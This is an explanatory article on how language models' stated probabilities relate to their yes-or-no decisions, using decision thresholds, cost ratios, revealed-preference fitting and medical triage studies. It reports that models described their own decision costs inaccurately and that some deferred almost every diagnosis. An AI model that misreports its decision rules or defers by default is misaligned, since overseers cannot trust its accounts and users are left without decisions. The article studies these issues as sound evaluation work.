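# Stated probabilities and yes-or-no decisions in language models, and how wording changes them

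## How a probability settles a yes-or-no decision

A language model is an AI system that produces text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. When a user asks a model how likely an event is, the number it gives is its stated probability. The model makes a decision when the user asks it to choose between two actions, one right if the event occurs and the other right if it does not. In decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, the probability determines which action to choose once someone has specified how bad each possible mistake would be. Researchers use this connection to test whether a model's decisions follow from its stated probabilities, and whether they still do when the same choice is worded differently.

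The test matters to anyone who wants to treat a model's stated probability as the reason for its recommendation. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical system that fails to ask patients follow-up questions. The system may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat each question as a burden on the patient, and these faults need different fixes. A developer can use stated probabilities to tell them apart only if those probabilities are related to how the system acts.

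In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) give language models the profile of a 70-year-old man with a body mass index of 24.4 and no high blood pressure, diabetes or history of cardiovascular disease. One prompt asks for the probability that he has chronic kidney disease, as a number between 0 and 1. Another repeats the profile and asks whether to recommend screening him for the disease. If a model answers 0.12 to the first prompt (an invented figure), should it answer yes or no to the second?

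### Expected cost and the decision threshold

Either answer can be a mistake. A false positive is acting when the event does not occur, such as screening a man who turns out to be healthy. A false negative is failing to act when it does, such as leaving a man with kidney disease unscreened. The loss from a mistake is measured relative to the correct decision, so a correct decision has zero loss even when it involves paying for a test. The loss from a false negative is how much worse off a sick patient is without the screening than with it, after allowing for the price of the test.

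Nobody knows in advance which mistake is on the table, so the comparison has to run on expected cost, which is the cost of a mistake multiplied by the probability of making it. Write p for the probability of disease. Not screening is a mistake with probability p, and screening is a mistake with probability 1 − p. Screening is therefore at least as good as not screening when

p × (cost of a false negative) ≥ (1 − p) × (cost of a false positive).

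Now divide both sides by the cost of a false positive, and write r for the cost ratio, the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive. The condition becomes p × r ≥ 1 − p. Adding p to both sides gives p × (1 + r) ≥ 1, and so

p ≥ 1/(1 + r).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability at which acting and not acting are equally good. It depends only on the ratio of the costs, so mistakes that cost 900 and 100 euros give the same threshold as mistakes that cost 9 euros and 1 euro.

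The rule is old, and several fields use it. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) takes it from the computer scientist Charles Elkan and contrasts it with labelling a case positive whenever its probability exceeds one half, which is right only when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In medical statistics, *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula by weighing the benefit of treating a sick patient against the harm of treating a healthy one.

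Doctors often use the formula in reverse, starting with a threshold and working out how much worse one error is than the other. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, which implies that missing one such cancer is as bad as doing nine unnecessary biopsies. The ratio is nine rather than ten because a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

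### One decision in three wordings

Since the threshold and the cost ratio determine each other, a user can give a model the same instruction in more than one way. Here are three for the man with the kidney question:

- Screen him if the probability that he has the disease is at least 10%.
- A false negative costs 9 times as much as a false positive.
- A bet gains 9 points if he has the disease and loses 1 point if he does not. Declining it pays nothing. Accept or decline?

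At p = 0.12, the threshold wording requires only a comparison. The probability is above 0.10, so the answer is to screen. The cost wording requires a calculation. Not screening has an expected cost of 0.12 × 9 = 1.08 and screening has an expected cost of 0.88 × 1 = 0.88, so the answer is again to screen. Accepting the bet is worth 0.12 × 9 − 0.88 × 1 = +0.20 points on average, so the answer is to accept. This value is the expected cost of not screening minus the expected cost of screening. At p = 0.08, all three answers reverse, because the probability is below 0.10, the expected costs are 0.72 for not screening and 0.92 for screening, and the bet is worth −0.20 points.

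Wordings like these are formally equivalent, meaning that an agent that minimises expected cost would take the same action under each of them at any given probability. Smolin and Wilder build matched sets of them at four cost ratios to test whether the wording alone changes a model's choices. The table also shows what each ratio implies for a patient with a probability of 0.12.

| Cost ratio r | Decision threshold | Equivalent bet | Expected cost of not screening at p = 0.12 | Expected cost of screening at p = 0.12 | Value of the bet at p = 0.12 | Better action |
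|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | gain 2, lose 1 | 0.24 | 0.88 | −0.64 | do not screen |
| 4 | 20% | gain 4, lose 1 | 0.48 | 0.88 | −0.40 | do not screen |
| 9 | 10% | gain 9, lose 1 | 1.08 | 0.88 | +0.20 | screen |
| 19 | 5% | gain 19, lose 1 | 2.28 | 0.88 | +1.40 | screen |

Ratios like these come up in ordinary medical decisions. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, a 5% threshold implies that an untreated disease is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

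The threshold can also be calculated when the payoffs are not framed as a bet with a stake of one point. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for turning rewards into costs. An action's cost in each outcome is the best payoff available in that outcome minus the action's own payoff. Suppose a worker can take a flat fee of 100, or work for 1,000 that is paid only if an event occurs. If the event occurs, the flat fee leaves the worker 900 short of the best payoff. If it does not, the contingent deal leaves the worker 100 short. The cost ratio is 9 and the threshold is again 10%, although the prompt mentions no error, penalty or percentage.

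All of this holds for a risk-neutral agent, which values a gamble at its average payoff however much the payoffs vary. A risk-averse agent might turn down a bet with an average payoff of +0.20 and still screen the patient.

### Why a "no" at 60% need not be a contradiction

Suppose a model puts the probability of disease at 60% and recommends against screening. These answers can be consistent, because the prompt didn't say how bad each kind of error would be. If a false positive were twice as bad as a false negative, r would be 0.5 and the threshold 66.7%, so "no" would be the right answer. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) borrows an everyday example from Elkan, in which a bank can rationally refuse a large credit-card transaction that is most likely legitimate, because fraud would cost so much more than a lost sale.

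The same holds for any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Either action is better under some cost ratio, so a single decision without stated costs reveals only a bound on the ratio r. A "no" at 0.60 fits every r below 0.67 (0.40/0.60), and a "yes" at 0.12 fits every r of 7.33 or more. Vickers and colleagues note that a clinician can't use a prediction model's estimate of a 40% cancer risk to make a decision without knowing whether 40% counts as high or low. No single ratio is correct for every patient. At the same estimated risk, a doctor may want to act early for a patient with school-age children and hold off for an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures.

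A bound can still show that a model weighs harms unreasonably. Vickers and colleagues would consider it unreasonable for any patient or doctor to demand a risk above 20% before accepting a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis. A model that refuses a kidney test at a 60% probability of disease acts as if the unnecessary test were worse than the missed disease. The fault lies in this strange weighting, which should worry a hospital, but the probability and the decision do not conflict.

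Smolin and Wilder include a screening prompt that leaves out the costs and allows only two answers, recommending screening or recommending against it. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues hold that no action is justified when the costs are missing, and in part of their work they count an answer as correct only if it gives the probability, names the missing cost and declines to choose. That standard suits a test of whether a model notices missing information, but it seems too strict for ordinary use, where someone who asks whether a relative should get tested expects the model to assume sensible costs.

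Once the prompt states the payoffs, the probability mostly determines the yes-or-no decision. Smolin and Wilder ask how to interpret a model that gives an event a 60% probability but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. If the bet wins 2 points or loses 1, its expected value is 0.60 × 2 − 0.40 × 1 = +0.80 points, so any risk-neutral agent with that probability would accept it.

### Accuracy, calibration and consistency

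Three properties of a model's answers are easy to run together:

- *Accuracy* is how well the answers tell apart the cases in which the event occurs from those in which it does not.
- *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: among patients who get 0.12, about 12% should have the disease.
- *Consistency* is whether the decision is the one that the stated probability and the costs require.

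A model can sort patients correctly by risk and still be poorly calibrated. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all the outputs of a good cancer prediction model by ten. Patients at higher risk still get higher numbers, so the model sorts them exactly as well as before, but a patient at 40% risk now gets a figure of 4%. If the threshold for a biopsy is 10%, he forgoes it. That decision is consistent with the 4% figure, but it may leave an aggressive cancer in place.

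A model can be calibrated and still be nearly useless if it doesn't distinguish patients who have a disease from those who don't. About 18% of the patients in Smolin and Wilder's kidney test set have the disease. A model that gives every patient a probability of 0.18 is calibrated on that set, and if it recommends screening all of them at a 10% threshold, its decisions are also consistent with its probabilities.

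A model fails on consistency alone if its probabilities are accurate and calibrated but it declines to screen the man at 0.12 after the user has set the threshold at 10%. An evaluation of the probabilities alone would pass this model, which is why Yamin, Tang and colleagues separate the questions. A decision-maker can sincerely hold a wrong belief and act consistently with it. Training might instead distort the probabilities a language model states, so that they do not reflect whatever governs its choices.

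The size of an error in the probability is also a poor guide to the harm it does. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) notes that an error which crosses the threshold changes the decision, while a larger error on the same side may not. If the true risk is 12% and the threshold is 10%, a stated probability of 9% changes the decision, but one of 50% does not. The expected loss from a wrong decision depends on how far the true probability is from the threshold. The loss is (1 + r) times that distance, measured in units of the loss from one false positive. When r is 9, it is 0.20 for a patient whose true risk is 12% and 4 for a patient whose true risk is 50%.

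Miscalibration can flip decisions even when the probabilities look moderate. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives the example of an overconfident statistical model that pushes probabilities towards the extremes, so that a true probability of 40% comes out as 22.9%. With r = 2, the threshold is 33.3%, so the patient should get the intervention, but the model's estimate rules it out. A calibration check would catch this error, but a consistency check would not.

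### Separate prompts, answer formats and sampling noise

The way researchers collect probabilities and decisions from a model affects how many mismatches they find between the two. Smolin and Wilder obtain 16 answers about each case: one numerical probability, two coarser judgements of likelihood and 13 yes-or-no decisions. In each prompt, they tell the model to reason first and then finish with its answer in a fixed form. The coarser judgements are multiple choice, with one scale running from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and the other listing five ranges of probability. Coarse answers can be hard to compare with a decision threshold. For example, one of the five ranges for kidney disease runs from 7.49% to just under 13.02%, so a model that picks it could have an estimate on either side of a 10% threshold.

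Researchers also choose whether to ask for the probability and the decision in the same conversation. In experiments on people, asking for a belief can change the action that follows. Yamin, Tang and colleagues avoid this by asking for the two in separate contexts, so the model can't see its earlier answer when it decides. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues ask for the probability both separately and together with the decision. They first ask for it five times, without mentioning actions or payoffs, and average the answers. Then they open a fresh context with the same evidence and a decision problem, and ask the model for both a probability and an action. Comparing this probability with the earlier average shows whether the payoffs changed the estimate, and comparing it with the action shows whether the model took the payoffs into account when deciding.

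A language model draws each word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution, so its answer to the same question can vary and researchers need to collect several. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Smolin and Wilder use a temperature of 1, and Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues use 0.7. A temperature of zero removes most of the randomness, but *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) warns that commercially hosted models are not fully deterministic even then. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues note that users of production models often cannot see or set the temperature.

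How much the answers vary depends on the task as well as the setting. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), which tested judgements about the meaning of sentences, reports nearly identical answers on repeated sampling at temperature 1 and stable answers across the whole range from 0 to 2. Temperature has little effect when almost all of a model's probability is on one response. Answers varied more when models estimated medical probabilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the same probabilities five times, on four diagnostic tasks. The standard deviation of the repeated answers averaged about 0.10, ranging from 0.04 for Llama 4 Scout on diabetes to 0.17 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on infant crying.

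Spread of that size produces mismatches near a threshold even without an error of reasoning. Suppose a model's repeated answers about the man with the kidney question average 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.04, which is at the low end of what Yamin, Tang and colleagues measured. A threshold of 0.10 lies half a standard deviation below the average. If the answers follow a normal curve, about 31% of them fall below the threshold, and a model that recommends screening every time would seem to contradict itself in those cases.

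Mismatches are more common if the model forms a fresh estimate each time it decides, even if it follows the rule perfectly on that estimate. The reported number and the estimate behind the decision are then two independent draws, and they land on opposite sides of the threshold 2 × 0.31 × 0.69 of the time, or about 43%. Averaging five probability reports cuts the chance that the reported figure falls below 0.10 from 31% to about 13%, but the single decision is still as noisy as before, so the mismatch rate only drops to about 36%. Researchers can do more by also repeating the decision and measuring how often the model acts, or by comparing each action with the probability given in the same response. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues use the second method to score whether a model has applied the costs.

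Sampling noise also inflates any measured gap between two sets of probabilities. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues therefore estimate the gap expected if the model's probabilities did not shift. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.04 in both contexts, their formula gives an average absolute difference of about 0.035 between one answer and the mean of five answers. Only a gap clearly larger than that is evidence that the payoffs changed the model's probabilities.

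However, noise rarely changes the decision when the average answer is far from the threshold. With the same standard deviation of 0.04 and a threshold of 0.10, an average answer of 0.20 is two and a half standard deviations above the threshold, and fewer than 1% of answers fall below it. Noise therefore does not explain why a model that averages 0.60 would decline to act on an explicit 10% threshold.

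## The cost ratio a model acts on, by default and when told one

A stated cost ratio determines the decision threshold, and researchers can also infer a ratio from the threshold. They compare a model's stated probabilities with its decisions on many cases to estimate the probability at which it starts to act. This threshold gives the implied cost ratio, the one that best explains the model's decisions given its stated probabilities. A single decision only bounds the ratio, as the "no" at 60% did, but a few hundred decisions at different probabilities can narrow it down. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference, because it relies on what people choose rather than what they say they want.

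### Recovering the ratio from choices

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for the probability in each case and, in a separate context, for its decision. They then fit a standard choice model from economics to these pairs of probabilities and decisions. A language model may sometimes fail to act when the probability is above its threshold, or act when it is below. To allow for this inconsistency, the choice model gives each action an expected cost plus a random term that the researcher can't observe.

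With the usual assumption about the random term (a Gumbel distribution, which leads to what economists call a logit model), the log-odds of acting equal the difference between the two expected costs. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of acting divided by the chance of not acting. Write c_FN for the cost of a false negative and c_FP for the cost of a false positive. For the decision whether to screen a patient,

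log-odds of screening = p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP = −c_FP + (c_FP + c_FN) × p.

This is linear in p, so an ordinary logistic regression of the decisions on the stated probabilities recovers both costs. The line crosses zero at p = c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN) = 1/(1 + r), where the model screens half the time.

In these invented data, a model has stated probabilities for 36 patients and has decided, in separate conversations, whether to screen each of them.

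| Stated probability | Patients | Patients screened | Share screened | Log-odds of screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 | 1 | 11% | −2.08 |
| 0.15 | 9 | 3 | 33% | −0.69 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 6 | 67% | +0.69 |
| 0.35 | 9 | 8 | 89% | +2.08 |

The log-odds rise by 1.39 for each 0.10 increase in the probability, so the slope is 13.86. Extending the line back to p = 0 gives an intercept of −2.77. The cost of a false positive is therefore 2.77, and the cost of a false negative is 13.86 − 2.77 = 11.09. The implied cost ratio is 4 and the fitted threshold is 20%. The costs can't be read as euros or years of life, because doubling both costs and the random term would not change the probability of any choice. Yamin and colleagues therefore fix the size of the random term and report only ratios.

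The same fit shows how consistently a model applies its cost ratio. A strict cost minimiser with a ratio of 4 would screen everyone at 0.25 and 0.35 and nobody at 0.05 and 0.15. The invented model's decisions match that rule for 28 of the 36 patients, a match rate of 78%. If its log-odds rose twice as steeply around the same threshold, the ratio would still be 4, but the expected match rate would be about 89%. How consistently a model applies its ratio is therefore separate from whether the ratio is sensible.

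The method can't estimate the cost ratio precisely when the decisions hardly vary. If the model had screened all 36 patients, the data would show only that its threshold was at most 5%, and therefore that its cost ratio was at least 19.

The revealed-preference study also let models defer a diagnosis, which adds a third cost. Suppose a false positive costs 1, a false negative 4 and a deferral 0.5. If the probability of disease is p, ruling it out costs 4p on average and diagnosing it costs 1 − p. Ruling it out therefore beats deferring only when p is below 12.5%, and diagnosing it does so only when p is above 50%. In between, the model should defer. If a deferral costs only 0.02, the model should defer at every probability from 0.5% to 98%.

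### Defaults that nobody chose

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, applied the two-action version of the method to emergency triage. They used written cases from Ramaswamy and colleagues' earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer health product released in early 2026. That test varied each patient's race and sex, the stated barriers to care, and a cue that might mislead the reader, producing 1,248 variants in all. In one prompt, a patient describes their symptoms and asks for the probability that they need emergency care. In another, the same patient asks whether to go to the emergency department now, yes or no.

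DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5, and GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 each answered at three levels of reasoning. When the prompt didn't state the costs, the implied ratios ranged from a moderate to a strong preference for avoiding missed emergencies. They differed between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. A hospital that switched to a newer model, or raised its reasoning level to get better diagnoses, might therefore change how many healthy people it sends to the emergency department, even with the same prompt.

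Defaults were more extreme in the revealed-preference study, where models could decline to decide. It covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and infant crying, and tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In some of these settings the models deferred almost every time, which gave an implied cost of deferral close to zero, unrealistically low for a clinic. The prompt may have encouraged deferral, because its first question was whether the model could make a decision at all, and its second was what the model would decide if it had to.

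Yamin and colleagues tested whether noise in the stated probabilities could have produced these ratios. They added random errors that moved the probabilities by about 10% on average, and the median implied ratio under the default prompt changed by at most 2.5%. Replacing single probabilities with averages of five answers changed the ratios by less than 2%. Random noise can cause many individual mismatches near a threshold while barely moving the estimated threshold.

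A systematic error in the probabilities is harder to dismiss, because the implied ratio is calculated from the probabilities a model states, whether or not they are accurate. A model that always states half the true risk and acts when its stated risk reaches 10% has an implied ratio of 9. Yet it acts only on patients whose true risk is at least 20%, as someone with accurate probabilities and a ratio of 4 would. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues found that most of their models were poorly calibrated on the triage cases. Two models with the same implied ratio may therefore lead to quite different care.

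### Costs that models report

Instead of fitting the costs, a developer could try asking the model what costs it uses. The revealed-preference study did this with two prompts. One asked the model to help design a diagnostic support system and give relative costs for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral. The other described a particular patient and asked for costs suited to that case.

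Every model reported a higher cost for a false negative, relative to a false positive, than its decisions implied. GPT-5 also overstated the relative cost of deferring at both reasoning levels. The table gives the share of decisions that match a strict cost minimiser's, first using the costs the model reported and then using the costs fitted to its choices.

| Model | Reported costs, in general | Reported costs, for the patient | Fitted costs, default prompt | Fitted costs, own probability shown | Fitted costs, reference probability shown | Fitted costs, costs stated in prompt |
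|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 73.7% |

With high reasoning, the costs GPT-5 reported matched 58% of its decisions, and the fitted costs matched about 75%. The gap was much larger with minimal reasoning, where the reported costs matched fewer decisions than picking one of the three actions at random, which would match a third on average. In that setting, the reported costs matched none of GPT-5's decisions on diabetes, while the fitted costs matched 98.6%.

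Yamin and colleagues conclude that models describe their own decision rules unreliably. The results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 support this, with two reservations. First, both prompts asked what the costs *should* be, so some of the gap may be between a model's ideal and its practice. A doctor may likewise sincerely believe that missing a cancer is fifty times worse than an extra scan, yet not order scans as often as that belief implies. Second, the comparison favours the fitted costs, because they were chosen to explain the same decisions they are scored on.

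Llama 4 Scout is an exception. In three of the four tasks, the costs it reported for particular patients matched its decisions better than the fitted costs did (68.0% against 49.5% on heart disease, for example). This can happen because the fit maximises the likelihood of the choices, not the number of matches. It may also mean that no fixed set of costs describes this model well. On heart disease, the fitted ratio is a poor summary of the model's decisions because it matches only about half of them.

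High match rates can also mislead. If a model always defers, a fitted rule that always defers will match it almost perfectly, but this doesn't show whether the model weighs one harm against another.

### Showing the model a probability

For the fourth column of percentages in the table, the researchers took the probability a model had stated in one conversation and added it to the decision prompt in another. GPT-5 with high reasoning then made the decision its fitted costs implied in every case, up from 74.6% of cases. DeepSeek R1 rose from 73.1% to 94.5%. Supplying a reference probability, estimated from patient data or from a network of probabilities specified by clinicians, had a similar effect.

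Part of this improvement probably comes from removing sampling noise, since the researcher and the model now use the same number.

Noise can't fully explain this, however, because the implied costs also changed. When a probability was stated, models deferred less and acted as if deferral had a higher cost relative to a wrong diagnosis, although the prompt hadn't mentioned costs. An explicit 0.30 seems to make a model more likely to decide rather than defer, even when the model produced that number itself.

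A developer who wants consistent decisions might have the model state a probability first and then decide with that probability in the prompt. On these results, the decisions would follow a single rule more closely, but that rule would differ from the one the model followed before, and someone would need to measure it. This doesn't always make decisions more consistent, though. On diabetes, the match rate of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning fell from 98.6% to 72.0% when the prompt included its own probability.

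### Stating the costs

If a model's default cost ratio is unsuitable, the prompt can state the costs. To measure how well this works, Yamin and colleagues refit the implied ratio after the instruction and calculate how much of the distance from the default to the target the model has covered, measured in doublings. For example, if a model's default ratio is 2 and it is told to use 8, the target is two doublings away. A refitted ratio of 4 means the model has covered half the distance, 16 means it has overshot by half the distance, and 1 means it has moved the wrong way. Covering 80% to 120% of the distance counts as approximately on target, which in this example means a ratio between about 6.1 and 10.6.

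Most movements went in the right direction, but the amounts varied a great deal:

- GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up approximately on target, though it moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings.
- GPT-5 with minimal reasoning moved the wrong way in 25.0% of settings and was the most likely to stop short of the target.
- Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot.
- DeepSeek R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way.

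The ratio of false negatives to false positives moved in the wrong direction more often than the cost of deferral did. The match rates in the last column of the table, around 75%, compare a model's decisions with the costs refitted after the instruction. They don't measure how well the model followed the instruction, because its decisions can match the refitted costs even when those are far from the costs the user asked for.

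In the triage study, some models followed the stated ratio much more closely. The prompts gave seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, which correspond to thresholds from 99% down to 1%. GPT-5.4 followed them closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the two DeepSeek V4 models did so over most of the range when they could reason before answering. Without reasoning, these three models' thresholds barely changed with the ratio and stayed low, so they readily sent patients to the emergency department even when the prompt made an unnecessary visit the far worse mistake.

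At every reasoning level, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the requested direction, but by too little, and the shortfall was largest at extreme ratios such as 0.1 and 100. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model told to use a ratio of 100 acts as if it were 30. Its threshold is then 3.2% instead of 1%, so it wrongly sends home every patient whose risk is between 1% and 3.2%. Whether that matters depends on how many patients are in that range. Further training might reduce the shortfall, and Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues train models to apply stated costs.

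Stated costs worked better in triage than in the earlier diagnostic tasks, but the two studies differed in several ways. The triage models were mostly newer and chose between two options rather than three. Both prompts listed the costs as numbers, but the triage prompt also told the model that it had training in decision analysis and instructed it to minimise expected cost, whereas the diagnostic prompt only asked it to consider the costs. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so it is too early to credit the newer models alone. Neither study shows what cost ratio a model will apply if a clinic writes "please err on the side of caution".

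A single threshold also fitted the triage decisions better. For each model and prompt, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues counted how often the decision matched the one implied by the model's stated probability and recovered ratio. Agreement was generally between 80% and 100%, whether or not the model followed the instruction, because the comparison uses the ratio each model actually acted on. The higher figures may partly reflect the simpler choice, since triage has no option to defer.

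The triage study also tried prompts that stated the probability threshold directly. One such prompt told the model to say yes if the probability of needing emergency care was at least 0.09, which matches a cost ratio of 10. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues state that the results were similar to those with cost ratios. They cite a plot of requested against recovered thresholds at five levels, from 0.09 to 0.91. In this plot, models with reasoning generally stay near the requested value, and models without it remain too low. But the caption describes the plot as the cost-ratio results redrawn on a threshold scale, so it is unclear which prompts produced the points. Even if the fitted thresholds are similar, a model could still give different answers for the same patient under the two wordings, and only a case-by-case comparison can detect this.

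### Predicted and realised gains

If an implied cost ratio describes how a model decides, it should also predict how much an instruction will improve the model's decisions. Yamin and colleagues tested this in the diagnostic tasks by scoring decisions against the patients' true conditions, using the costs stated in the prompt, and comparing two percentages.

The predicted gain comes from simulating a strict cost minimiser that uses the model's stated probabilities. It decides first with the model's default implied costs and then with the stated costs. If its total loss falls from 200 to 120 (invented figures), the predicted gain is 40%. The realised gain comes from the model's own decisions with and without the instruction. If the model's loss is 210 without the instruction and 168 with it (also invented), the realised gain is 20%.

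Across models, tasks and stated costs, the correlation between predicted and realised gains was 0.56. Models whose default costs were furthest from the user's tended to improve most when told the user's costs, but the predictions explained only about 31% of the variation in realised gains (0.56 squared). The correlation rose to 0.91, or about 83% of the variation, when the simulation used the costs refitted after the instruction instead of those in the prompt.

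The increase suggests that the first prediction went wrong mainly because models adopted the stated costs imperfectly, rather than because their decisions could no longer be explained by probabilities and costs. But the 0.91 is high partly because the refitted costs come from the same decisions whose losses they are used to predict. Those costs are also unavailable until the model has responded, so 0.56 is the relevant figure for someone deciding in advance whether to add a cost instruction.

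Giving a model accurate probabilities also changes the costs it acts on, so a forecast of the gain that ignores this change can be misleading. When the simulation replaced the model's probabilities with the reference ones but kept its original costs, the correlation between predicted and realised gains was −0.26. The cases predicted to benefit most tended, if anything, to benefit less. When the simulation also used the costs the model acted on after seeing the probability, the correlation rose to 0.75.

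### Missed emergencies at ChatGPT Health

In a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health recognised only 48% of clear emergencies and sent about 10% of other patients to the emergency department unnecessarily. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues argue that much of the failure came from the costs the system acted on rather than from a lack of medical knowledge.

Their argument starts from how well the models rank patients by risk. On the 576 variants with a clear verdict from physicians, the four models they highlight, run at high reasoning, gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time (a measure called the AUROC). The four include GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran the product. A system that ranks patients this well could catch most emergencies at a suitable threshold. The other models in the comparison caught 94%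 to 100% by default, but they also sent 12% to 28% of the remaining patients to emergency care unnecessarily.

Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit increased the share of emergencies it caught by "roughly 50%", without more unnecessary referrals. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues don't say whether this gain is relative or in percentage points, or what share the model reached. Starting from the product's 48%, a relative gain would give about 72% and a 50-point gain about 98%. The larger figure fits better with the model's ranking ability. If its probabilities followed bell curves, a model with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch about 85% of emergencies at a false-alarm rate of 10%. This is an inference from the curve, though, and neither 72% nor 98% is a reported result.

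Costs may not explain the whole failure. The product caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate, so changing the threshold alone could not close the gap. By default, every model configuration in the study, including GPT-5-mini, also leaned towards avoiding missed emergencies, while the product leaned strongly towards avoiding false alarms. Low stated probabilities could explain this difference, because a model that acts at 20% will still send home a patient with a real emergency if it puts the probability at 10%. Instructions that the company added to the product could also explain it.

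Nobody outside the company can check the second possibility, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and the company has not disclosed its hidden instructions, safeguards or exact settings. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues found, however, that the product's published decisions agreed most often with those of GPT-5-mini at medium and high reasoning, which makes that model a reasonable stand-in. They describe their comparison as an analysis of implicit priorities, not an audit.

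There is also less evidence on clear emergencies than the number of cases suggests. Only 64 of the 576 variants were emergencies, and with 16 variants per case, they would come from four underlying cases. A wider analysis that also counted borderline cases as emergencies had 640 emergencies among 1,248 variants. The reported improvement there was smaller, roughly 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals.

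The study suggests a method that hospitals can use even if the model isn't calibrated. Clinicians review a modest sample of local cases and state the ratio they want. The hospital then finds the threshold on the model's stated probabilities that would have minimised the total cost of errors in that sample. For the imaginary model that always states half the true risk, a ratio of 10 means acting at a true risk of 9.1%, so the threshold on its stated probabilities should be about 4.5%. The hospital can apply that threshold outside the model or put the equivalent ratio, 21, in the prompt. Applying it outside seems safer for any model that responds weakly to instructions. Either way, the hospital has to repeat the exercise when the model or the mix of patients changes.

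### Whether the costs register inside the model

When a stated cost ratio doesn't change a model's decisions, the model may have failed to encode the ratio, or it may have encoded it without using it. Decisions alone can't separate these explanations, but with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can examine the computations that lead to an answer. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, using Qwen-2.5 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion). These older models answered in one word, without reasoning first.

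Each prompt described one of 768 women from a public diabetes dataset and asked whether her risk was HIGH or LOW. Most prompts also stated one of 11 cost ratios, from 1:20 to 20:1, in one of three phrasings. The models gave no numerical probability, so the study has no implied cost ratios. Liu and colleagues instead measured each model's log-odds of answering HIGH rather than LOW.

To test whether the models represented the stated costs, the researchers recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer. They averaged the activations separately for prompts in which a missed case cost more and prompts in which a false alarm cost more, then checked whether activations for new patients fell on the correct side of the midpoint between the two averages. In Llama-3.1-70B, this separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly throughout the first 30 layers. That separation could reflect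 only the wording, which differed between the two kinds of prompt. Stronger evidence comes from the layers where the decision formed, where the activations still showed which error cost more, along with the patient's risk. A similar probe recovered that risk about as well as conventional statistical classifiers do, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.83.

This information seemed to be connected to the answers only in the two larger models. In Qwen-2.5-32B, the more the activations for a patient shifted when the costs were reversed, the more the answer tended to shift towards HIGH, with a correlation of up to 0.73. The figure for Llama-3.1-70B was 0.66. In the two smaller models the correlation was moderately negative. These are associations, and Liu and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the answers would change.

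A model's answers can be linked to its activations and still move in the wrong direction. Raising the relative cost of a missed case from 2 to 20 should push a model towards HIGH, and raising the relative cost of a false alarm by the same amount should push it towards LOW. The table shows the average shift in the log-odds of HIGH for each change, with the missed case first, so a correct response is a positive number followed by a negative one.

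| Model | "The cost of a false negative is X times…" | "X times as costly as…" | "X-fold more serious than…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.71 / −0.24 | +0.18 / +0.04 | −0.14 / −0.22 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | +0.46 / −0.67 | +0.15 / +0.26 | −1.45 / +0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.07 / +0.12 | +0.33 / +0.22 | +0.14 / +0.12 |
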